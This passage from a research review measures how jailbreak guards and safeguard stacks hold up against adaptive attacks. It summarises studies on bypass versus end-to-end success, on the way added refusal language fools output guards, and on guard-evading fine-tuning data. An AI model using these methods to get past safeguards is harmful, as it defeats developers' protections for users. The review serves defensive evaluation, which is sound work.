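|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard | 70% | 9.1% |
| PromptGuard | 57% | 6.5% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 24% | 4.2% |

Llama Guard blocked 30% of the prompts but lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the blocked prompts must have been ones Llama 3 would have refused anyway. The two models seem to catch the same obvious attacks, so the guard adds less protection than you would expect from its detection rate. GuardReasoner blocked about three quarters of the prompts and stopped a little over half of the successful attacks.

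Moving the same guards to the output changed the success rate little. It was 8.8% with Llama Guard, 5.4% with WildGuard and 3.7% with GuardReasoner. For output guards, Wang and colleagues count a pass only when harmful text gets through, so the pass rate equals the success rate and isn't comparable to the 70% or 35% for input guards.

#### Only the jailbreaks that worked

Chang and colleagues come closest to measuring how many jailbreaks that work on a bare model get past a guard. They took the attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with weak refusals, and kept only those that drew an unsafe answer according to StrongREJECT's automated judge. Then they checked how many of these each guard caught.

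About 41% of the jailbreaks that worked on the bare model got past Llama Guard 4's input check. Its output check caught 14% of those, which left 35% of all the working jailbreaks undetected. With the OpenAI filter, 56% got past the input check and the output check caught only 3% of them, leaving 54.5% undetected. Adding a guard would therefore cut the bare model's attack success rate by about half to two thirds, depending on the guard.

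The second check helped much less here than in some of the tests by Xin and colleagues. When AutoDAN attacked Mistral, Llama Guard's input check missed 33% of prompts and its output check reduced that to 13%, so the output check caught about 60% of what the input check missed. With PAIR on the same model, it caught only about 30%. The benefit of a second check depends on whether the guard rates the answer as more harmful than the prompt, which varies with the attack and the kind of request.

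Chang and colleagues' own guard missed only 11.5% of the working jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.6% of their benign set. It compares prompts and answers with stored examples of jailbreaks and with summaries of attack methods from research papers. The examples included prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced for JailbreakBench, and the papers covered AutoDAN and TAP, so the guard's lead over Llama Guard 4 comes partly from its stored information about these kinds of attack.

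## What changes when the attack is optimised with the guard in view?

Xin et al., Chu et al. and Chang et al. all aimed their attacks at the target model, and the guard screened whatever those attacks produced. An adaptive attacker instead keeps searching until a prompt gets past the guard and gets an answer from the target model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against this kind of attack, first separately and then stacked.

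### Seven safeguards, one at a time

The target models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the requests were the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. The safeguards work in different ways:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text, much like a perplexity filter.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for odd tokens without using a language model.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters, of the same kind as Llama Guard, screens both prompts and answers.
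- Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the target model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.
- A refusal-priming system prompt makes the target more inclined to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator runs several copies of the prompt with random character changes, checks whether most copies draw a refusal or an answer, and returns a response from the majority.

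Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the statistic and the probes so that each blocked about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. Their main attack was a genetic search for fluent prompts, modelled on AutoDAN. They ran it separately against each safeguard and allowed it to return only prompts that the safeguard did not block. When a safeguard changed what the model generated, the search scored the changed output. They ran each search three times with different random choices.

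For comparison, they also sent the requests in their original wording and with the same ready-made suffix added to each. The suffix attack was therefore static, with no search against each safeguard. The table shows the results on Vicuna, with success measured end-to-end.

| Safeguard | Blocked, genetic search | Blocked, fixed suffix | Blocked, original wording | Success, genetic search | Success, fixed suffix | Success, original wording |
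|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74% | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 7% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 32% | 7% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe, middle layer | 0% | 22% | 89% | 73% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, early layer | 0% | 0% | 21% | 75% | 32% | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | – | – | 75% | 13% | 3% |
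| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | – | 65% | 5% | 3% |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the suffix and none of the fluent ones, so a developer who tested it only on suffixes would think it was a perfect defence. Against the genetic search, only the guard model made a large difference, cutting the success rate from 74% to 3%. The aggregator helped a little, and the rates with the other five safeguards were within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

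In a conventional test with requests in their original wording, the middle-layer probe scored a harmful request higher than a benign one 93% of the time. It blocked 89% of the harmful requests, but this lowered the success rate only from 7% to 3%, because few of them drew a harmful answer even without the probe. It blocked nothing against the genetic search. The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, so it was probably detecting topics more than harm.

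### A different search reverses the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with an attacker model like PAIR's. Unlike PAIR, it kept the genetic search's objective, the probability of an agreeing opening. These are the success rates on Vicuna for the two searches:

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
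| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |

The attacker model tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, while the genetic search tried 720. The smaller budget may explain why the attacker model did worse against most safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard. Of the 300 attempts against the guard, 55 succeeded only with the attacker model and 6 only with the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the attacker model rewriting the request itself, while the genetic search only adds text around it.

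The attack produced harmful answers in 58 of 300 attempts (19%) with the guard and 67 (22%) without it, and the margin of error around the guarded rate includes the unguarded rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts against the guard failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because the study's defended searches start from prompts already optimised on the bare model and so get extra search time. Even so, the results give no clear sign that the guard helped against this attack.

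The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the genetic search but was the most effective safeguard against the attacker model. If a developer could use only one safeguard, the choice would therefore depend on which attack they had tested.

### Do the same behaviours fall?

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of prompts, the share that gets past both is

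p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 10%. If their failures are independent, 1% of prompts get past both. If the correlation is 0.62, the share is 6.6%.

An adaptive attacker complicates this calculation by writing a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ask three questions that must be answered separately: whether attacks tailored to each safeguard succeed on the same behaviours, whether the same prompts get past different safeguards, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

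For behaviours, the correlations between pairs of safeguards other than the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations may not reflect shared weaknesses, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation with no safeguard. They ran the genetic search three times on Vicuna alone and compared which behaviours the attack succeeded on in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, this means that the attack succeeds in both of two runs on about 67 of the 100 behaviours, only in the first on 7, only in the second on 7, and in neither on 19.

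No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the control's average. The highest was only 0.026 above it, while the control's three values differed by up to 0.094. Pairs that included the guard had correlations close to zero because the guard blocked nearly everything and so had few failures to correlate.

Much of the agreement comes from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. To measure this, the study fits the model

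log(P / (1 − P)) = α_d + u_i,

where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, α_d reflects the safeguard d, and u_i reflects how easy behaviour i is to elicit. The values of u_i had a standard deviation σ of 2.73. In a model of this kind, the behaviour's share of the variance is

σ² / (σ² + π²/3) = 7.45 / (7.45 + 3.29) ≈ 0.69.

The choice of behaviour accounted for 69% of the variance, and chance within a behaviour for the other 31%. The term α_d captures differences between safeguards, which count towards neither share. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often attacks on each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard, the average correlation between safeguards dropped from 0.585 to 0.171, excluding pairs that included the guard.

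This experiment cannot distinguish weaknesses the safeguards share from the tendency of any attack to succeed on the easy behaviours, so the results do not show that the safeguards fail independently. The conclusion held when the researchers used a human's labels, where available, instead of the automated grader's.

### Do the same prompts get through?

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven defended searches and 100 from the undefended one. On Vicuna, the guard blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly statistic 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none.

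Neither the filter nor the early-layer probe did anything, so both returned Vicuna's own answers and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. This could be mistaken for evidence that the two safeguards have exactly the same weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the model without safeguards on the same prompts to catch this kind of error.

On Llama 2, the same check showed that the safeguard with the higher block rate was the less useful one. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with results from the bare model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but results with it had a correlation of 0.520 with those from the bare model, so it had a larger effect on which attacks succeeded.

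### Attacking the whole stack

Finally, the genetic search attacked all the safeguards at once, and a prompt had to get past every one. The table compares the result with a prediction, the share of behaviours for which the attack succeeded in every separate test. Each row covers 300 attempts.

| Target and stack | Attacked together | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
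| Vicuna, all seven | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, without the guard | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, without the guard | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard included, attacks succeeded too rarely for a meaningful comparison. Without the guard, the stack did worse than predicted on both targets. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna. Each pair let through 7 to 9 points more than predicted, and none did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

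They attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search could explain much of them. Each run on the bare model breaks about 74 behaviours, but two runs have only about 67 of these in common. The same prediction method would therefore be off by 7 points even without safeguards, which is close to the gaps for the four pairs. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the prediction further. They are still right to advise against combining the results of separate tests to estimate how a stack will perform.

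False refusals are better evidence of interaction, because measuring them involves no search. With no safeguard, Vicuna failed to answer 8% of JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests. The guard alone raised this to 26%, and all seven safeguards together raised it to 83%. Of the 100 requests, 23 got an answer with every one of the safeguards when it was used alone, but not with all seven together. The seven together also refused 398 of 400 benign requests sampled from OR-Bench.

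Adding the other six safeguards to the guard cut successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300, a difference well within chance. The combined system also refuses most of the harmless requests in the test.

### What two small models from 2023 cannot show

The study depends on attacks that sometimes succeed. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours even with no safeguard. The three control correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too unstable for comparison. Vicuna gave clearer results because it is easier to attack, but for the same reason it does not represent current models with stronger refusal training well.

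The full stack on Llama 2 could still be vulnerable, even though all 300 attempts against it failed. Even if those attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. A better search might also succeed much more often. Prompts optimised against the perturbation aggregator drew harmful answers from the bare Llama 2 on 42% of behaviours, compared with 15% for prompts optimised on the bare model itself. The main search had therefore badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was even without a safeguard.

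The small targets may also make guards look more effective than they would be when protecting a more capable model. A heavily disguised request is useful to an attacker only if the target can understand it. In tests by Xin and colleagues, CodeChameleon's encrypted requests worked far more often on an unguarded GPT-4o than on Vicuna. A stronger model could therefore answer more of the prompts that a guard fails to recognise.

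Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one guard model, one set of behaviours and only single-turn attacks. They make no claims about proprietary systems or the largest models.

### Adaptive attacks on other guards

Three other studies used newer guards or targets. *DUALBREACH* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 93.67% against GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3, measured on the text GPT-4 generated. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports 71% success on ClearHarm against a pipeline with input and output guards, where an earlier rewriting attack had 0% success. It counted only delivered answers that the judge scored as maximally harmful. In *Claudini* (2026), attack algorithms designed by AI agents got up to 80% of 40 weapons-related ClearHarm requests past OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. This study measured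 success only by the guard's verdict.

The 80% is a guard bypass rate, while the 93.67% and 71% are end-to-end success rates.

### Tests of deployed classifiers

Developers have tested their own guards mainly by paying people to try to break them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version did about as well on synthetic tests and increased refusals by only 0.38%.

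*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of four successive designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This criterion measures harmful text that reaches the user.

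| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One guard that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap guard, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found an attack that got the production version to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. That version also refused only 0.05% of real user traffic, which makes it far more practical than a stack that refuses most benign requests.

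The falling vulnerability rate is encouraging, but the last figure is based on one discovery. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time if discoveries were independent. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed between rounds.

Other testers have had more success. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage design that has no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its automated attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5. OpenAI says that UK AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that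 it retrained parts of its classifiers in response to some of them.

UK AISI also measures how long a jailbreak takes. According to Computer Weekly, it found a way past every system it tested, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT in about six hours. These times depend on the testers' skill, tools and access, so they can't be converted into success rates like those for Vicuna and Llama 2.

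## Why can a high guard bypass rate go with little harmful output?

How much harmful text an attacker would get depends on how the target model responds to the prompts that pass the guard, so a guard bypass rate like the 80% in *Claudini* doesn't measure it.

### From bypass to harm

Let b be the guard bypass rate, h the share of passing attempts that give the user a harmful answer, and E the end-to-end success rate. If a blocked attempt never does harm, then

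E = b × h.

A high bypass rate with little harmful output therefore always means a low h.

All three rates must be calculated over the same unit, such as prompts or behaviours. Suppose an attacker sends ten prompts for each of two behaviours, and only one of the 20 prompts gets past the guard, where it produces the harmful output. The bypass rate is 5% per prompt, but the success rate is 50% per behaviour.

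For a system that screens both prompts and answers, the identity splits further:

E = b_in × h_in × m.

Here b_in is the share of prompts that pass the input guard, h_in is the share of those that the target answers harmfully, and m is the share of those harmful answers that the output guard misses. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts pass the input guard, the target answers 20 of them harmfully and refuses 70, and the output guard misses 5 of the 20 harmful answers. Then E is 5%. But the 70 refusals also pass the output guard, so 75 of the 100 attempts pass both guards and the bypass rate is 75%.

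### What two published rates can show

Most papers don't report h. Some report b and the undefended success rate, a. These two rates set limits on E if they describe the same attempts.

E is the share of attempts that both pass the guard and draw a harmful answer. This overlap can't be larger than either group, so E is at most min(a, b). The share of attempts in at least one of the groups is a + b − E, which can't exceed 1, so E is at least a + b − 1. Together,

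max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ E ≤ min(a, b).

In the formulas for their rates, Xin and colleagues apply the judge and both filter checks to the same prompts and answers, so the bounds apply to their results. They do not report the figures in the last two columns below, which are calculated from their published rates.

| AutoDAN on | Undefended success, a | Passes both checks, b | End-to-end success, E | Harmful among those that pass, h |
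|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Llama Guard | 98% | 13% | 11% to 13% | 85% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI filter | 6% | 45% | 0% to 6% | 0% to 13% |

The attack with the higher bypass rate delivered at most about half as much harmful text as the other attack. Comparing only their bypass rates would have suggested that it delivered more.

GPT-4 was the judge, and *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that GPT-4-based judging overstates attack success by 27% on average. An overstatement of that size would be enough to reduce the bottom of the Mistral range to zero.

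The upper and lower bounds differ by min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b). They are therefore most useful when either rate is close to 0% or 100%, and least useful when both are 50%, where E could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. E is close to the bypass rate if the target complies with nearly every prompt, and close to the undefended rate if nearly every prompt passes the guard.

### The target refuses what the guard passed

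The simplest reason for a low h is that the target model itself refuses prompts that get past the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's refusals separately from the target's. The guard returns a fixed refusal text when it blocks a prompt, so they counted its blocks by matching that text exactly, then used an automated judge to count the target's refusals among the remaining answers. The same method can be applied to stored answers from an earlier experiment without rerunning it.

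The guard was WildGuard, which screened only prompts. The targets were InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, open models that accept both images and text. The attack disguised each of 100 HarmBench requests as a coding task and as a formal logic problem. The range and the last column are again calculated values.

| Target and disguise | Passes guard | Undefended success | Range from the bounds | Measured end-to-end success | Harmful among those that pass |
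|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, coding | 72% | 57% | 29% to 57% | 48% | 67% |
| InternVL3, logic | 70% | 39% | 9% to 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Pixtral, coding | 72% | 60% | 32% to 60% | 44% | 61% |
| Pixtral, logic | 70% | 51% | 21% to 51% | 31% | 44% |

The bypass rate barely changes across tests, but end-to-end success ranges from 25% to 48%. The guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in each test but prevented only 9 to 20 successes, because many of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

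In all four tests, multiplying the bypass rate by the undefended rate gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the measured end-to-end rate. This estimate is reliable only when the guard's blocks are unrelated to which prompts would have succeeded. It is less accurate when the guard mostly blocks prompts that the target would refuse anyway, as Llama Guard did in the tests on Llama 3 by Wang, Ji and colleagues. The estimate there was 7.0%, but the measured rate was 9.1%.

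#### Who gets credit for the refusals

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the guard's share of all refusals, which is the number of prompts it blocked divided by the sum of those blocks and the target's refusals. For InternVL3 with the coding disguise, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the target refused 34, a share of 28/62, or 45%. The guard's share was 41% to 45% across the four tests, so most of the refusals came from the target.

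The share changed completely when the guard read something else:

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks per 100 prompts | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 0% |
| The disguised prompt, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | 99% |

The last case can't occur in deployment, because an operator receives only what the attacker sends. It can occur in a test if the software gives the guard the benchmark's original request by mistake. When this happened, end-to-end success fell to 1%, and the guard's benefit looked three to six times as large as it was. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a reference implementation that stores only one prompt per example, so it can't distinguish the original request from the disguised version. They found related weaknesses in other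 released code but no published results inflated by them.

When the request was in an image, the guard's bypass rate was 100%, so the bounds imply that end-to-end success should equal undefended success. In a separate test with 100 undisguised requests, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, neither of which reads images, passed every request, but the share that drew a harmful answer differed widely between the two target models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 4% with either guard and 6% with no guard. On Pixtral, it was 59% and 61% with the two guards and 60% with no guard.

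The guards also passed every benign request that came as an image, so their verdict did not depend on the content, and this bypass rate is a misleading measure of their accuracy.

The share of refusals has limits too. It doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, since some of the prompts the guard blocks are harmless in effect. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges can count the same answer as both a refusal and harmful. For InternVL3 with the coding disguise, 72 prompts passed the guard, and the judges counted 34 refusals and 48 harmful answers among the responses, so at least 10 answers counted as both.

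### Refusals pass the output guard

When a guard screens answers, every refusal by the target can raise the bypass rate. In the earlier example, the target answered 20 of 90 prompts harmfully, 75% of attempts passed both checks, and 5% got a harmful answer through. Suppose better training cuts the harmful answers to 4, of which the output guard misses 1. The target refuses the other 86 prompts, and those refusals pass. The bypass rate rises to 87%, so the guard appears to have become worse, even though the system is safer because end-to-end success has fallen to 1%.

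Xin and colleagues report an extreme case. When they ran DeepInception against Qwen2.5, the OpenAI filter, Llama Guard and o3 flagged none of the answers, which gave all three guards an output bypass rate of 100%. The judge also found none of the answers harmful, so passing them was correct.

Guards learn from their training data to pass refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data behind two guards. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

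These labels are reasonable for real refusals, but a guard trained on them can learn to rely on refusal wording instead of checking the rest of the answer. Feng and colleagues found that adding refusal language to harmful answers could change WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful" on 38% of them, compared with less than 1% for neutral sentences. For two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers, the rate was around 5%, roughly the same as with neutral sentences.

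An answer that passes the output guard may be a real refusal or a harmful answer that resembles one. Wang, Ji and colleagues counted only harmful answers as bypasses of output guards, which keeps real refusals out of the bypass rate. This method requires researchers to judge the answers as well as record the guard's verdicts.

### The altered prompt no longer does its job

Rewriting a prompt to get it past a guard can also make it less likely to produce harmful output. The rewritten prompt may no longer contain a harmful request, as with the off-topic prompts that Mehrotra and colleagues found in PAIR's output. A guard is right to pass such a prompt, but this still counts as a guard failure when the bypass rate is based on the original request. Another rewritten prompt may still contain the harmful request, but in a form that the target model can't follow.

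In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted both the prompts that passed a guard and the harmful answers that resulted. They started with 92 malicious prompts flagged by Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small input guard from Meta, and altered each in three ways, called A, B and C here. They then sent the prompts that passed to two target models.

| Alteration | Prompts that passed | Harmful answers from GPT-4.1 Mini | Harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B |
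|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 28 | 6 |
| B | 71 | 41 | 33 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Alteration A got every prompt past the guard, but B produced more harmful answers on both targets. On Llama 3.1, about 7% of the prompts that passed with A led to a harmful answer, compared with 46% for B. He et al. attribute the difference to how well the targets could still understand the request.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking, because the paper gives B's bypass rate on the same guard as 71 of 92 (77%) here and 92% of 100 prompts elsewhere.

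Attacks can also backfire in tests that measure only harmful output. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with attack prompts, averaged over all systems. But three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain requests. They may have failed to interpret the altered requests. The benchmark's developers also suggest real robustness, evaluation errors, and refusals triggered because a prompt looked like a jailbreak, rather than by its content. The results don't show which of these happened.

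Whether the target refused a prompt or misunderstood it matters when an operator replaces the target with a more capable model. As the CodeChameleon results suggested, the new model may follow prompts that the old one misunderstood, which would raise h. It may still refuse those that the old one recognised as harmful. Labelling each failed attempt, for example as "refusal" or "misunderstood the request", would help separate these cases.

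### The guard and the judge measure different harms

A guard usually checks for forbidden content, while a judge usually checks whether the answer fulfils the request, so their verdicts on the same answer can differ.

Xin and colleagues ran several guards over the same answers and got very different verdicts. For TAP on Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 judged 31% of the answers harmful, while the OpenAI filter flagged 4% of the same answers, Llama Guard 15% and o3 66%. If only the output check counted, the bypass rate would be 96%, 85% or 34%, depending on the guard.

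If GPT-4's verdicts are correct, the OpenAI filter missed at least 27 of the 31 harmful answers in every 100. But if o3's verdicts are correct, GPT-4 failed to identify more than half of the harmful answers. Running more attacks would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as harm.

Dual-use requests, which ClearHarm tries to avoid, can widen the gap between the bypass rate and harmful output. When a guard passes such a request and the target model gives a harmless answer, the bypass rate rises even though neither model has made an error.

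The amount of harm measured also depends heavily on whether answers get a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success was 22.6% when they counted each answer as a success or failure, and 52.7% when they weighted answers by severity and gave credit for partial leaks of harmful information. A paper that uses the yes-or-no count may therefore report little harm even though many answers contain some of what the attacker wanted.

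The 52.7% is an average severity, not a share of attempts, so it can't be used as E in the identity. To use the identity, researchers must choose a threshold for harm and apply it to every answer.

### Pleasing the guard can weaken the attack

An adaptive attacker has to get a prompt past the guard and also get a harmful answer from the model, and a change that helps with one may hurt the other. Suppose prompt A has a 90% chance of passing the guard but only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer if it passes, while prompt B has a 50% chance of passing and a 40% chance of producing a harmful answer if it does. A search that optimizes only for passing the guard picks A, which succeeds about 1% of the time, even though B would succeed 20% of the time.

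The clearest measurements come from an attack on fine-tuning, so they apply to prompt attacks only by analogy. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data after a guard removes harmful examples. *Virus* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could get harmful training data past the guard and weaken the model's refusals. It used Llama Guard 2 as the guard and Llama 3 8B as the model. The harmful score in the table measures how unsafely the model behaved after fine-tuning.

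| Uploaded data | Guard | Data that passed | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data only | On | 100% | 4.1 |
| Attack data | Off | 100% | 35.3 |
| Attack data | On | 44% | 14.4 |
| Attack data optimised only to pass | On | 100% | 14.1 |

Optimising the data raised the share that passed the guard from 44% to 100%, but the harmful score fell slightly. If the optimised data had been as potent as the original, the score should have been near 35.3, the result with the original data and no guard. Optimisation removed about two thirds of the data's effect above the harmless baseline.

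Huang and colleagues suggest that data optimised only to pass the guard did little damage because it no longer changed the model's weights in the same direction as the original data. They measured a similarity of 0.826 between the gradients of the two, where 1 means the same direction. When the search also aimed to preserve the harmful effect, the data again passed the guard at rates of up to 100% and did more damage.

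For prompt attacks, Xin and colleagues conclude that some advanced attacks evade detection but succeed less often. Their results on Vicuna give only limited support for this, because the apparent trade-off depends on two of the nine attacks. CodeChameleon passed the OpenAI filter most often (81%) and had the lowest success rate (12%), while random search never passed and had the highest success rate (98%). Among the other seven attacks, AdvPrompter had both the lowest success rate and the lowest pass rate, while AutoDAN had the highest pass rate and tied for the highest success rate.

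*DUALBREACH* and *STACK* also reported high end-to-end success against guarded systems, so a prompt can bypass the guard and still elicit harmful output from the target model. Measuring how much success an attacker has to give up to bypass the guard requires testing each guard together with its target, not the guard alone.

### High success on the target, little harm delivered

Conversely, an attack can nearly always work on an undefended target but produce almost no harmful output once a guard is in place. Random search on Mistral succeeded 99% of the time without a guard, but almost nothing passed Llama Guard, so the bounds on end-to-end success rounded to 0%.

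The output check alone would have caught nearly all of the answers. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 99% of them and the OpenAI filter flagged 94%. When an attack makes the target model comply fully, the output guard receives plain harmful text to classify.

In another example, Zhang and colleagues found that Pixtral with no guard gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests sent as images. With a guard that could read images, the rate fell to 2%.

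*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports a 100% success rate without a guard, which is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a guarded system. If the target always complies, the end-to-end success rate equals the guard bypass rate, which those tests didn't measure.

### When the guard does more than block

The identity and the bounds assume that a guard either stops an attempt completely or leaves it unchanged. Some guards do neither. If h′ is the chance of harm when the guard does intervene, the full equation is

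E = b × h + (1 − b) × h′.

For a guard that replaces the whole answer with a stock refusal, h′ is zero and the shorter equation holds.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on language models that control robots. GPT-4o turned instructions into a robot's actions in a household simulator, and five attacks altered a set of 300 unsafe instructions. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes. The hazard rate is the share in which the robot causes the harmful result, such as a fire. The table shows averages over the attacks, and the last column is calculated from the other two rates.

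| Guard | Can ask for a new plan | Bypass rate | Hazard rate | Lowest hazard rate the bounds allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – |
| AgentSpec | No | 80.5% | 35.6% | 28.2% |
| RoboGuard | Yes | 82.1% | 23.9% | 29.8% |
| RoboSafe | Yes | 7.2% | 5.8% | 0% |

Fewer than half of the unsafe instructions led to harm even without a guard. An instruction that passes the guard doesn't always lead to a successful action, because the robot has to carry out a plan as well as produce one.

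AgentSpec and RoboGuard had similar bypass rates, but the hazard rate was about 12 points lower with RoboGuard. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to replanning. When RoboGuard detects a violation, it sends the plan back so that the language model can write a safer one.

RoboGuard's hazard rate is also below the minimum that the bounds allow, both on average and for each of the five attacks. Replanning can't fully explain this under the paper's definition of bypass. If the guard never intervened in 82.1% of episodes, it could have changed the plan in only 17.9%. Making all of those episodes safe would have reduced the hazard rate only to 29.8%, but the observed rate was 23.9%. The bypass figure may include episodes in which RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted the next, or the robot may have behaved differently in the guarded and unguarded runs. In either case, the 82% figure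 doesn't reliably measure how often the guard failed.

Harm can also occur even when a guard intervenes. Under one attack, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a hazard rate of 4.35%, so some harmful episodes were not bypasses. RoboSafe checks actions one at a time, so the robot may already have done something dangerous before the guard stops it. The difference between the two rates is only about one episode in 300. RoboSafe's hazard rate was low, but it also interrupted 91% of safe instructions.

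#### Guards that write answers

A guard like Llama Guard is itself a language model, so it can write something other than a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and found that two sometimes answered the prompt instead, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. According to Young, the output included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. He suggests that fine-tuning had not fully replaced the models' earlier training as general assistants.

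Young detected the failures automatically by looking for long, conversational responses, and checked only a sample by hand, so these percentages don't measure how often the output was harmful. He also limited each response to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left the guards little room to write the complete articles he describes.

Whether this text reaches a user depends on the software around the guard. Normally the software reads the guard's verdict and discards the rest. If the guard writes an answer with no verdict, the software might block the request, which prevents the harm, or pass it to the target model, which is an ordinary bypass. It might also display the guard's output by mistake, which could give the user harmful text even if the target model would have refused.

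## How do we know that an answer judged harmful is harmful?

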